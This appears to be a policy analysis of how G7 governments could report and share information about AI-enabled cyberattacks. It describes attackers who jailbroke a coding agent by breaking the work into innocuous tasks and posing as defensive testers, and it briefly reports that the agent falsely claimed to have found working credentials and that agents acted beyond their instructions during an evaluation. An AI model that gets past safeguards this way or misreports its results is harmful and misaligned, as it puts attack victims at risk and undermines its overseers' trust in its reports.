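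The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of digital products. Heaton (2026), in *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, says that a manufacturer sends its report to the incident response team in its main country of business, and ENISA receives it at the same time. According to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026), ENISA runs a single reporting platform for this, which is meant to replace separate notifications.

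The act does not require a manufacturer to send an early warning when an AI model finds a dangerous flaw in a program that nobody has exploited. That seems right as a general rule, given how many flaws the models are finding. But a capable model can shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack, so waiting for known exploitation will sometimes give other organisations very little notice.

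#### The United States, the UK, Japan and Canada

A common G7 limit of 24 hours would fit EU law and the UK bill fairly easily, but the United States would have more difficulty. Mascellino reported in November that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, although CISA encouraged others to do so voluntarily. CISA's rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure, would extend the duty to many companies but give them 72 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the rule.

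Rules with the same time limit can still lead to reports on different days because the clock doesn't always start at the same point. Under NIS2, it starts when an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* explains that under CIRCIA, it would start when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened. A company that needs two days to decide whether a strange login was an attack could therefore report five days after first seeing it and still meet a 72-hour limit.

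The UK's current rules have a more basic weakness. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that operators of essential services only have to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of those services. If an intruder enters a water company's network, looks around and waits, the company may never have to report it, even though neighbouring companies would want to know.

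The bill would close much of that gap. It would cover incidents capable of having a significant impact, and those that seriously affect the confidentiality or integrity of a system (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In September the government widened the test again by changing the data that providers must consider (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Narayan told Parliament that ministers were also considering near-miss reporting, which could help in cases where someone stops an AI agent just in time.

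Japan's law covers intrusions and events that could cause them, but it applies only to designated operators of core infrastructure and leaves the time limit to ministerial orders. Canada's bill also includes incidents that "may interfere" with a vital service. Canada's federal financial regulator already expects banks and insurers to report serious technology and cyber incidents within 24 hours, a shorter limit than the bill would set.

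#### What AI developers have to report

The rules for AI developers are slower and have larger gaps. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. A model's deception of its developer can count, but only if it materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe.

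Most AI-enabled attacks would fall far below those levels. If a gang used a frontier model to copy one hospital's patient records, SB 53 probably wouldn't require the developer to report it. The law is designed for catastrophes, which makes it a weak source of early warnings about ordinary attacks.

The EU's code of practice is much closer to what a G7 scheme would need. It treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, and it covers cyberattacks in which the developer's model took part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The AI Act requires all developers of models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they signed the code, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

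Neither rule clearly covers a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Anthropic promised in June to tell the US government about significant bypasses, but that promise covers only one company and one government. The G7 could ask other developers to make the same promise, ideally with a shared scale for rating the severity of bypasses.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

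On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

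The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a real security company with defensive tests. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities it did not name.

The timeline below assumes that Anthropic detected the activity on 15 September and that one European victim heard about it on 25 September. Both dates are consistent with Anthropic's account. Some of the rules were not in force at the time.

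| Date in 2025 | Event or time limit |
|---|---|
| 15 September | Anthropic detects suspicious activity |
| 20 September | Five-day limit in the EU code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 25 September | Anthropic's ten days of investigation end, and the European victim learns of the intrusion |
| 26 September | The victim's early warning is due under NIS2 |
| 28 September | The victim's fuller notification is due under NIS2; a US victim told on the same day would reach CIRCIA's 72-hour limit |
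| 30 September | SB 53's 15-day limit for the developer |
| 28 October | The victim's final report is due under NIS2 |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its account |

Anthropic published its article 59 days after the assumed date of detection, which was after every time limit in the table. It was in contact with authorities during the investigation, so the delay doesn't show that it told governments late. But public announcements are no substitute for confidential reports, because a bank that learned of the method only from the article had gone almost two months without a warning.

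Fewer of the limits would have applied than the table might suggest. SB 53 took effect only in 2026, and the known harm was far below its threshold. CIRCIA's reporting duty was not in force either. A British water company whose files the attackers had copied would probably not have had to report under the 2018 regulations, because its service would have continued. The EU code was in place and Anthropic had signed it, but it is debatable whether the breach was serious enough. It is also debatable when the reporting period began, because detecting suspicious requests on 15 September is not the same as knowing that a break-in had succeeded.

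The most awkward problem for a G7 scheme is that a developer may discover an attack before the victims do. If a victim first hears of an intrusion from the developer, the victim's 24-hour reporting limit starts only then. A tight limit for hospitals and banks is much less useful if the developer, which can see the whole campaign, is allowed five or 15 days to report it. Developers should probably have to give first notice of an attack in progress within about 24 hours, even if they get much longer to determine its extent.

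Even after two months of work, Anthropic's published account contained an error. It said the attack had involved thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some security researchers also complained that the report lacked the technical details defenders would need to search their own networks for signs of the attack. Anthropic could not simply count the successes recorded in its logs, because some of the model's reports of finding working passwords or secret information were false.

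In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported another attack of this kind, in which a jailbroken AI agent, one whose safeguards had been bypassed, attacked a European telecoms company for two weeks. If a company recognised such an attack as a significant incident on the first day, its early warning and fuller notification under NIS2 would both be due about 11 days before the attack ended. Other companies could use that time to look for the same intruder.

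### The outages of November 2026

A reporting scheme also has to handle events that look like attacks but aren't. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026).

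It was reasonable to suspect an attack at first, because several important organisations had failed within a week, only months after technology companies warned of a coming wave of AI-enabled attacks. An official in Tokyo or Berlin who saw the news would have wanted to know quickly whether to prepare for the same thing. Telling that official on the first day that the cause was unknown would have been accurate and useful. A false report that AI was attacking American infrastructure might have led other governments to disconnect systems that were working normally.

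There was an indirect connection with AI, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI models had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such work, while Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from AI. On a literal reading of the OECD's definition, a failure caused by such a repair could perhaps count as an AI incident, because AI use had indirectly led to disruption. But it clearly wasn't an AI-enabled attack, and a G7 alert system that treated it as one would soon lose its users' trust.

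Existing laws differ on whether these outages would have to be reported. NIS2 covers serious failures whatever their cause, so a European cloud company could have to send an early warning about a comparable outage even if a faulty update caused it. Under CIRCIA, a cyber incident involves interference "without lawful authority", which would probably exclude a company's own botched repair. If the G7 pooled only the reports required by each member's law, Germany might report an event that the United States would leave out.

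It would be sensible to accept early reports of unexplained failures, label them as unexplained, and require the sender to close the case just as promptly. The laws in the table focus mostly on the first notice and the later full report. A short message two days after the first notice, such as "this was a faulty update", may save other countries more work than either.

### Speed, accuracy and too many reports

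Reporting in two stages is the usual way to reconcile speed with accuracy. The UK government's *Incident reporting*, a factsheet on the bill, describes the 24-hour notice as "light-touch". The notice would identify the organisation, the affected service and the incident, and the fuller report would add the event's nature and consequences as far as the organisation knew them (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

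Even a short notice is a burden during a crisis. SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting* reported that British organisations lack confidence that they can meet the 24-hour deadline. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether an event qualifies for reporting. Engineers and lawyers can argue for a day before filling in a form that takes ten minutes. A G7 scheme could reduce this delay by accepting a notice marked "may not qualify" and promising not to treat it as an admission.

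Lower thresholds catch more attacks, but they also bring in more reports that nobody has time to read. Separate rules can also pile up, as in the United States, where a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements in 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A new G7 form for AI-enabled attacks would add to this overlap if companies had to fill it in themselves.

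The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text was not public in October, so companies could not yet check how well it fit. The easiest approach for the G7 would be to add no new reporting duties for victims and have national agencies pick out the few existing reports that matter to other countries. This approach would have the same gaps as national law.

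Fear of liability is harder to remove. A company that reports a break-in may give a regulator evidence of its own poor security, and customers or shareholders may later want the same report for a lawsuit. An AI developer also has to worry that a report could lead a government to restrict its model, as happened to Anthropic in June after a report from another company's researchers. Lawyers for either company would have good reason to recommend saying as little as possible until the facts were clear.

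Several laws offer some protection to organisations that report incidents. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA bars lawsuits over submitting a required report, and CISA can already protect voluntary reports from disclosure under a separate programme, as Mascellino notes. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law. These protections cover the act of reporting or the report itself. They don't excuse the weak password or missing update that let the attacker in, and they probably shouldn't.

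The main US protection for voluntary sharing has also been unreliable. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the federal government. It expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress extended it only to 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. In November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew it for ten years and cited AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A company deciding whether to report an attack it only partly understands will want to know that the protection will still exist if it is later sued.

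## Passing reports between G7 governments

Once a hospital or an AI developer reports an attack, the national body that receives the report has to decide which other countries need to know and how to reach them. The October statement lists four existing G7 groups in a footnote, according to 春夏冬. Together they include most of the right officials, but three mainly produce policy papers and the fourth deals only with finance. Urgent news travels faster through direct links between national cyber agencies, although some G7 members have much closer links than others.

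### The four groups in the footnote

| Group | Members | Track in 2026 | Typical work | Suitable for urgent news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials from digital ministries | Digital | Ministers' declarations, AI policy tools | No |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | Heads of national cyber agencies | Cybersecurity, led by the French agency ANSSI | Technical guidance, joint positions | It has the right people but no published alert procedure |
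| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Finance | Guidance and exercises for the financial sector | Yes, for finance |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministry officials who deal with cyber policy | Foreign | Positions on how states should behave in cyberspace | For diplomatic messages only |

The Digital and Technology Working Group prepares the digital ministers' meetings. In 2024 it asked the OECD to design a way to monitor the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In 2026 its track produced a shared vocabulary to describe how open an AI model is, and a tool that helps small businesses judge whether they are ready to use AI. The G7 declaration from May mentions contact groups on semiconductors and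 digital standards. The track could set up a similar list of named officials for AI incidents, but the declaration does not mention one.

Officials in digital ministries know the AI companies and the laws that apply to them, so they could help a cyber agency understand a developer's report. But these ministries don't generally run emergency desks, so an alert sent to one on a Saturday might go unread until Monday.

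#### The Cybersecurity Working Group

The members of the Cybersecurity Working Group run such desks or supervise the people who do. Italy's presidency set up the group in 2024. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* describes the group as a "community of practice" whose aims include sharing threat analysis. At that meeting, in Ottawa in May 2025, the agencies agreed to look further into joint technical advisories, which describe the traces an attack leaves so that other organisations can search their networks for them. A joint G7 advisory could be very influential, but it would probably take days or weeks to agree.

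The group met in Paris on 27 May 2026 and planned a second meeting for the autumn. Its Paris declaration does not return to the idea of joint advisories or set up any other way to send an alert. The heads of the agencies can phone one another, and meeting twice a year will make that easier, but this contact depends on individuals and could end when one of them changes jobs.

In that declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) warned that attackers were already using large language models and that AI systems had become valuable targets themselves. An attacker might tamper with a model's training, break in through a supplier or steal data from the system. The agencies also expected AI to help find more vulnerabilities, so they called for "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities". Shared incident reports could help governments decide which vulnerabilities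 to prioritize, because a flaw that attackers are using in Canada deserves priority in Japan too.

Canada also negotiated a statement for the group, with practical guidance for technical managers on the move to post-quantum cryptography.

#### The finance and foreign ministry groups

The Cyber Expert Group, which dates from 2015, coordinates incident response as well as policy, so it is the most promising of the four for passing on urgent news. It has also worked on AI. HM Treasury (2025) published the group's statement on the subject, and *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) describes its planned exercises. A central bank that learned of an attack on a payment system would have a good idea whom to call abroad. A hospital's report, though, would normally go to the cyber agency and might never reach this group unless banks were also in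 danger.

G7 leaders created the Ise-Shima Cyber Group at their 2016 summit in Japan. The group contributed to the 2017 Lucca declaration on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. It is well suited to discussing whether to accuse a government of an attack. For that discussion, governments need evidence about the attacker, which usually takes much longer to collect than the information other victims need to protect themselves.

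The G7 foreign ministers used this track when they met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026. Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, asked France to put recent attacks by suspected pro-Russian groups on the agenda, and France agreed, according to AsiaOne's *G7 ministers to discuss recent cyber attacks, Italy says* (2026). The ministers also promised to work together against North Korean cyberattacks, as *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026) reported. Their statement warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and other crimes, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). Such statements put political pressure on attackers and the states behind them, but they come too late to help a company that already has an intruder in its network.

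### The list of components for AI systems

The Cybersecurity Working Group's most detailed work on AI is a set of minimum elements for a software bill of materials, or SBOM. An SBOM lists the components of a piece of software, much as a food label lists ingredients. Germany and Italy led the work on a version for AI systems between August 2025 and February 2026, and the cyber agencies of all seven members published the result in May with the European Commission. It contains 50 elements in seven groups:

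- the list itself, including who wrote it and when
- the AI system as a whole, including how data moves between its parts and to outside services
- the models in the system, with their versions, producers and origins
- the datasets behind the models, including where the data came from and whether it is sensitive
- the software and hardware that run the system
- security measures, with links to information about known vulnerabilities
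- measurements of security and performance.

One element of an SBOM is the model's hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file is altered. Suppose ANSSI discovered that criminals had planted a hidden malicious function in a popular open-weight model. It could send the model's name and hash to the other members, and a German hospital with an up-to-date SBOM could check within minutes whether any of its systems contained that file. Without an SBOM, the hospital would have to ask each supplier and wait for the answers.

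This helps when the AI system is the target or the attacker's way in. It helps much less with an AI-enabled attack, because the attacker's model isn't part of the victim's systems and the attacker won't supply a list of its components. The hospital's SBOM could still show whether the hospital uses the ordinary software the attacker is exploiting, if the SBOM covers that software. A separate list of minimum elements for all software came out in July, replacing a US list from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) states that the list also applies to AI software.

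The AI list is voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) acknowledged that an SBOM is not enough without tools that compare it with warnings about vulnerabilities. The group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide or do on its own, but left it out, partly because members may deal with autonomy in different ways. The element would have been useful for incident response, because if an intruder takes over an AI agent, one of the first things other users of the same agent will want to know is what it can do without asking anyone. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops, so the element could still be added.

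### The outside bodies

The outside bodies that the statement names can help officials understand a report once it has arrived.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its current name after a meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

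The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the network's members jointly tested AI agents in 2025, including on cybersecurity. In 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which explains how to draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. If Canada reported that a particular model had broken into a power company, comparable tests could help Germany judge whether the model could do the same elsewhere with little human help. The first warning should go out before that judgement is made, because it might take days or weeks.

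An incident can also begin at a testing institute, as happened when AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. The institutes should therefore know how to reach their national cyber agencies quickly.

The OECD's working party on AI governance can help governments describe incidents in the same terms. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it collects cases from news reports, so an attack appears there only after the press has covered it. The standards bodies could make reports easier to combine. ISO and IEC, for example, already publish standards on managing security incidents and disclosing vulnerabilities. Another organisation, OASIS, publishes STIX, a widely used format for exchanging threat information between computers. The G7 could adopt STIX for the technical part of a report without waiting for a new standard.

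### Why a Hiroshima report is not an alert

Of the outside bodies and schemes, the Hiroshima reporting framework is the most likely to cause confusion, because its name contains the word "reporting". It started in February 2025. Nineteen organisations had published reports by that April, and the first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The 31 organisations with published reports on 2 October 2026 had used version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May. The number of Japanese companies taking part was seven in both April 2025 and October 2026, so the growth came from elsewhere.

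Version 2.0 has a simpler form and asks companies different questions depending on whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems. Organisations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update it once a year. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 had promised to take part by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion shop Zalando. Anthropic and Google were not on that list, though either could have submitted a report later. The number of participants therefore shows how widely the framework has spread, but it is a poor measure of how many frontier developers are covered.

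The OECD publishes each organisation's full answers under the organisation's name, which makes sense for a scheme meant to build public trust. But an incident alert usually has to stay confidential at first. If a company published the name of a hacked hospital and the unpatched flaw that let the attacker in, other criminals could use the information before hospitals abroad could act on it.

Suppose a developer files its yearly report in March and finds in April that a gang is using its model to attack hospitals. The March report could be accurate and still not help anyone respond to the attacks. Even if the developer updated the report immediately, the public and the gang would see the update at the same time as the cyber agencies.

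The code of conduct behind the framework asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents, including with governments. A company's Hiroshima report can explain how it does this, and a cyber agency could read the report before a crisis to learn what records the company keeps. The framework would be more useful still if it asked each developer to give governments, separately and in confidence, the phone number of someone who can be reached at night.

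### What to remove and who may read the rest

A national agency can't forward everything it receives. A victim's report may contain patients' data or a map of its network, and a developer's report may contain a customer's messages. Both can include trade secrets. NIS2 requires authorities to protect the victim's commercial interests and the confidentiality of its information when they tell other EU member states about an incident.

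Most recipients don't need those details. To look for the same intruder, a Japanese agency, for example, needs to know which software the attacker exploited, what traces the attack left, when it happened and whether it is still going on. It also helps to know whether AI involvement is confirmed, suspected or unknown. The government sending the report can usually leave out the victim's name.

Removing too much detail from a report can make one attack look like several. If Italy sends an anonymous report of an attack on a hospital to France and the United States, and both pass it on to Japan, Japanese officials may think there have been two attacks. A shared case number would prevent this without identifying the hospital. Careful editing also takes time, so an agency might send the technical traces within an hour and the fuller account the next day.

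Information about getting around a model's safeguards needs particular care, because a working technique can be copied and pasted. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure" for test results, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive material such as the details of a bypass. For incidents, agencies could similarly tell all G7 members that a bypass exists and how serious it is, but give the exact wording only to the developer and the few experts who need to test it.

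#### Labels for passing information on

Cyber agencies already use a shared set of labels, called the Traffic Light Protocol, to tell recipients how widely they may share information. The table shows what each label would mean if Italy sent the UK's NCSC a warning about an attack on a hospital.

| Label | Who may see the information | Could the NCSC warn British hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients | No |
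| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | No |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | Yes, if it protects them |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Yes, and they could tell other hospitals |
| CLEAR | Everyone | Yes, on a public website if it wished |

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) explains that CLEAR is for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". The choice between the middle labels matters more in an emergency. A cautious official may choose AMBER+STRICT to protect the first hospital, which would prevent the NCSC from warning the next one. It would often be better to split the message, marking the technical traces GREEN and anything about the victim RED.

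The labels have no legal force and depend on trust. They don't replace a government's own rules on classified information, which can be much harder to get around. By long-standing practice, an intelligence service does not pass an ally's secret to a third country without the ally's permission. If the United States sent Canada a classified message about an attack, Canada might be unable to warn Germany even if it could see that a German company was the next target.

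The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets the national team that receives a report about an exploited flaw delay sharing it with other countries if there are good cybersecurity reasons. If no fix exists, sharing the details more widely may do more harm than good. The G7 could accept such delays but require members to send a brief notice that they are withholding something, so that the others know to ask.

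#### Whether companies should take part

The G7 members could limit the exchange to governments. That would make it easier to keep secrets and avoid giving one AI company confidential information about a rival. But it would leave out the organisations that can act fastest. An AI developer can close an attacker's account within minutes, and a software company can start work on a fix.

At Evian the leaders leaned towards including companies, at least in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other under an agreement announced in 2025.

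Governments would probably do best to limit the full exchange to agencies and let each agency send selected details to the companies that can act on them. An agency may hesitate when it suspects that a company's own mistakes made the attack possible, but it could still send that company the technical details needed to stop the attack and leave questions of blame to the regulator.

### Faster routes that already exist

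The EU has the most organised system. Under NIS2, a national authority that learns of a significant incident affecting other member states has to tell them and ENISA without undue delay. France, Germany and Italy therefore have a legal duty to warn one another about such incidents, which doesn't depend on the G7. The national incident response teams also have their own network. NIS2 lets these teams cooperate with teams outside the EU and mentions the Traffic Light Protocol as a way to do so, but that cooperation is voluntary.

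Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia and New Zealand whose members also work together on cybersecurity. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the five countries published a rare call to action for organisations facing AI threats. Their private exchanges can be faster and more detailed than what they publish.

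Canada and the UK built on this when they renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October, a week before the G7 meeting. They promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They also plan regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models, and may lend each other staff and coordinate their tests. The announcement sets no deadline for reporting attacks, but it is more specific than the G7's October statement because it names a type of channel for sensitive information.

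Japan belongs to neither group. It can still deal directly with each of the other members' cyber agencies, but some of its other bilateral contacts are much too slow for passing on reports of attacks. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's digital policy talks with France in November were the first in about 23 months. Such talks are a good occasion to agree who will call whom in an emergency and to record the phone numbers.

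The agencies can also work together without using the G7's name. Agencies from at least six G7 countries put their names to the general software list from July, along with agencies from Australia, the Czech Republic and India. Attackers also target victims outside the G7, so an alert about widely used software may need a similarly broad group.

#### Police and UN contacts

In the late 1990s the G8, as the group became known when Russia joined, set up a network of police contacts available day and night. Police use it mainly to preserve electronic evidence in another country before someone deletes it. This could help after an AI-enabled attack, when Italian investigators might need an American developer to keep its records of the attacker's requests. But the network exists for criminal investigations, and an officer who secures the records doesn't necessarily warn other hospitals.

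The UN has a wider directory, launched in 2024, in which each country can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. States discussed it on 23 July 2026 in the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The directory is useful when a government has no other way to reach a country, or wants to ask whether an attack is coming from that country's territory. Within the G7, it works best as a backup list of contacts. It is open to all UN members, including Russia and China, so a G7 government would be unwise to use it to share details of an unrepaired flaw.

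### One report from Turin to Osaka

Suppose a hospital in Turin discovers on a Thursday evening that an intruder has reached its patient records through a flaw in remote-access software that hospitals in many countries use. The intruder is directing an AI model that an American company runs, but the hospital has no way of knowing that.

On Friday afternoon the hospital sends its early warning to ACN, Italy's cyber agency. The warning has to state whether the incident could affect other countries. The hospital's staff know only their own network, so they might answer "no", and ACN could then treat the break-in as a local problem. To avoid this, ACN would have to check for itself how widely the software is used. It could then alert the French and German teams and ENISA that evening.

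ACN then has to decide whether to tell the UK, Canada, Japan and the United States. No G7 agreement requires it to. Suppose it sends them a message on Saturday but marks it AMBER+STRICT, because the hospital has not agreed to let anyone else see the details. The NCSC in London can't pass the details to British hospitals. It asks ACN for a less restrictive label, but the official who can approve the change is away until Monday.

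The longest delay could be in Washington. CISA receives ACN's message on Saturday with AI involvement marked "unknown", so it has no particular reason to contact AI developers. The developer in this case noticed on Friday that an account was probing medical software and told its usual contact in another part of the US government. Both offices have followed their procedures, but each has only part of the information. CISA could close this gap by routinely sending the times and network addresses from serious foreign alerts to the main developers, if the sender's label allowed it.

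On Tuesday someone finally compares the two reports. The developer closes the account and finds that the same user has been attacking a clinic in Osaka and a pharmacy chain in Canada. The Canadian government gets the details that day through the Five Eyes. By then US intelligence has added classified information about the attacker, so officials have to prepare a separate version for Japan and Italy. If that takes until Thursday, the clinic in Osaka hears about the intruder a week after the hospital in Turin found it.

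## Responding jointly and rehearsing the response

An earlier message from Turin would have helped the clinic in Osaka only if the staff there knew what to do next. A joint response to an AI-enabled attack can involve six steps: a common warning, coordinated patching, action by the AI provider against the attacker's accounts, help for victims, public attribution (naming whoever was responsible) and sanctions. The G7 can't take any of these steps itself, because the powers to do so are divided between its members and private companies. At most, it can help them act at about the same time without contradicting one another.

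### Warnings and patches

Each national cyber agency can publish a warning whenever it likes. A common warning issued under several agencies' names saves companies from comparing seven versions, but the agencies have to agree on the text first. On 10 December 2021, a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool inside a great deal of other software, became widely known. Germany's cyber agency raised its alert to the highest level the next day. The Five Eyes countries published a joint advisory on 22 December, after attackers had been exploiting the flaw for almost two weeks. The advisory was thorough, but it came too late to replace the national warnings.

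The G7 could issue a joint warning of a few agreed sentences on the first day and add the technical detail later. The Cybersecurity Working Group is the obvious body to prepare the wording. ANSSI (2026) presents the group's May declaration as a commitment to strengthen coordination between the national agencies, but the group still has not published a procedure for joint warnings.

Without a joint response, the agencies may give conflicting advice. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in payment software, and the German agency tells banks to disconnect it while the Japanese agency tells them to keep it running and watch for intruders. Either instruction might be reasonable, but a bank that runs one system for both countries can't follow both. Customers who see the service shut down in Germany but not in Japan will also wonder which government knows more.

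The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025), written for the financial sector, suggests that members agree in advance to inform one another before publishing a statement, and not to comment on another member without its consent. Members could also prepare shared templates, and methods for disconnecting systems and safely reconnecting them. The principles are non-binding, but the group also offers them for use outside finance, so the cyber agencies could adopt much of this.

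Whoever maintains the software has the most power over patching. Governments can order their own departments to install a fix, and some regulators can press the companies they supervise, but most owners decide for themselves. Governments can still coordinate the timing. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the maintainer corrected, and AI models make that comparison faster. If one country's hospitals get the fix on Monday and another's on Thursday, the second country's hospitals are exposed for three days to a flaw that the fix has helped to reveal.

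Fixes released quickly can be incomplete or cause new failures. Log4j's first correction was incomplete, and its maintainers had released two more by 18 December 2021, so some organisations had to make urgent updates three times. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The US intelligence director attributed one of the November 2026 outages to hurried repairs.

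The usual precaution is to install an update on a few machines first and see whether they fail. That takes hours, which may be too long if attackers are already inside similar networks. A joint response could help establish which systems need the fix immediately, which can wait for testing, and what temporary measure (such as blocking outside access to one feature) will protect those that wait.

### The AI provider and the victims

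Once an AI provider knows which account the attacker is using, it can close the account, preserve its records and warn other providers. Governments can do much less directly. They can request these steps, and can usually obtain records with a court order. They also have blunter powers over whole models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and the US export controls in June cut off defenders along with everyone else. A joint request from G7 governments should therefore identify accounts or patterns of activity wherever possible, and leave the model running.

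Closing an attacker's account immediately isn't always best for the victims, because the provider may be able to see the attacker approaching other targets while the account is open. But every extra hour gives the attacker time to copy more files. Police and cyber agencies may disagree about when to close the account, and a provider that gets opposite requests from two governments will probably follow the one with legal power over it, which for most frontier models is the US government.

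The attacker may also move to another provider, or to an open-weight model on a private machine, where there is no account to close. A response plan that relied on the provider would fail in those cases, so the warning and the patches have to work without the provider's help.

Victims get most of their help in their own country, from the national cyber agency, the police and the specialist companies they hire. The EU also has a reserve of private response companies that can assist in a large incident. The G7 has no response team or budget for one, but its members can lend each other specialists.

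In their November 2026 declaration, the G7 Foreign Ministers (2026) welcomed projects to support Ukraine's civilian cyber resilience under the Tallinn Mechanism, which donor countries use to coordinate their aid and which Italy was then chairing. This longer-term help suits a country under attack for years, but a hospital in Canada that needed engineers by the next morning would have to find them another way.

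### Blame and sanctions

Each government decides for itself whether to publicly blame someone for an attack, usually based on intelligence it can't fully share. Agreement among several governments takes longer. For example, the NotPetya attack, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, began in June 2017. The United States and the United Kingdom publicly blamed Russia's military in February 2018, and the EU imposed sanctions connected with the attack in July 2020.

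AI involvement may sometimes make attribution a little easier, because the provider has payment details and a record of what the user asked for. But an attacker can use a stolen card and a false name, and identifying the model doesn't show who directed it. If a model acted outside its instructions, as in the Hugging Face incident, there may be no attacker to sanction, only a company whose precautions failed.

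The G7 can respond more quickly than through a joint investigation if one member reaches a finding and the others support it. In Paris, the G7 Foreign Ministers "recognized the United Kingdom's attribution of Iran's involvement" in an incident at the air base RAF Fairford on 27 September, about six weeks after it happened. Their declaration does not call the incident a cyberattack, so it is a precedent only for the method. Recognizing a finding is also weaker than making one, which may be why the other members could agree so soon.

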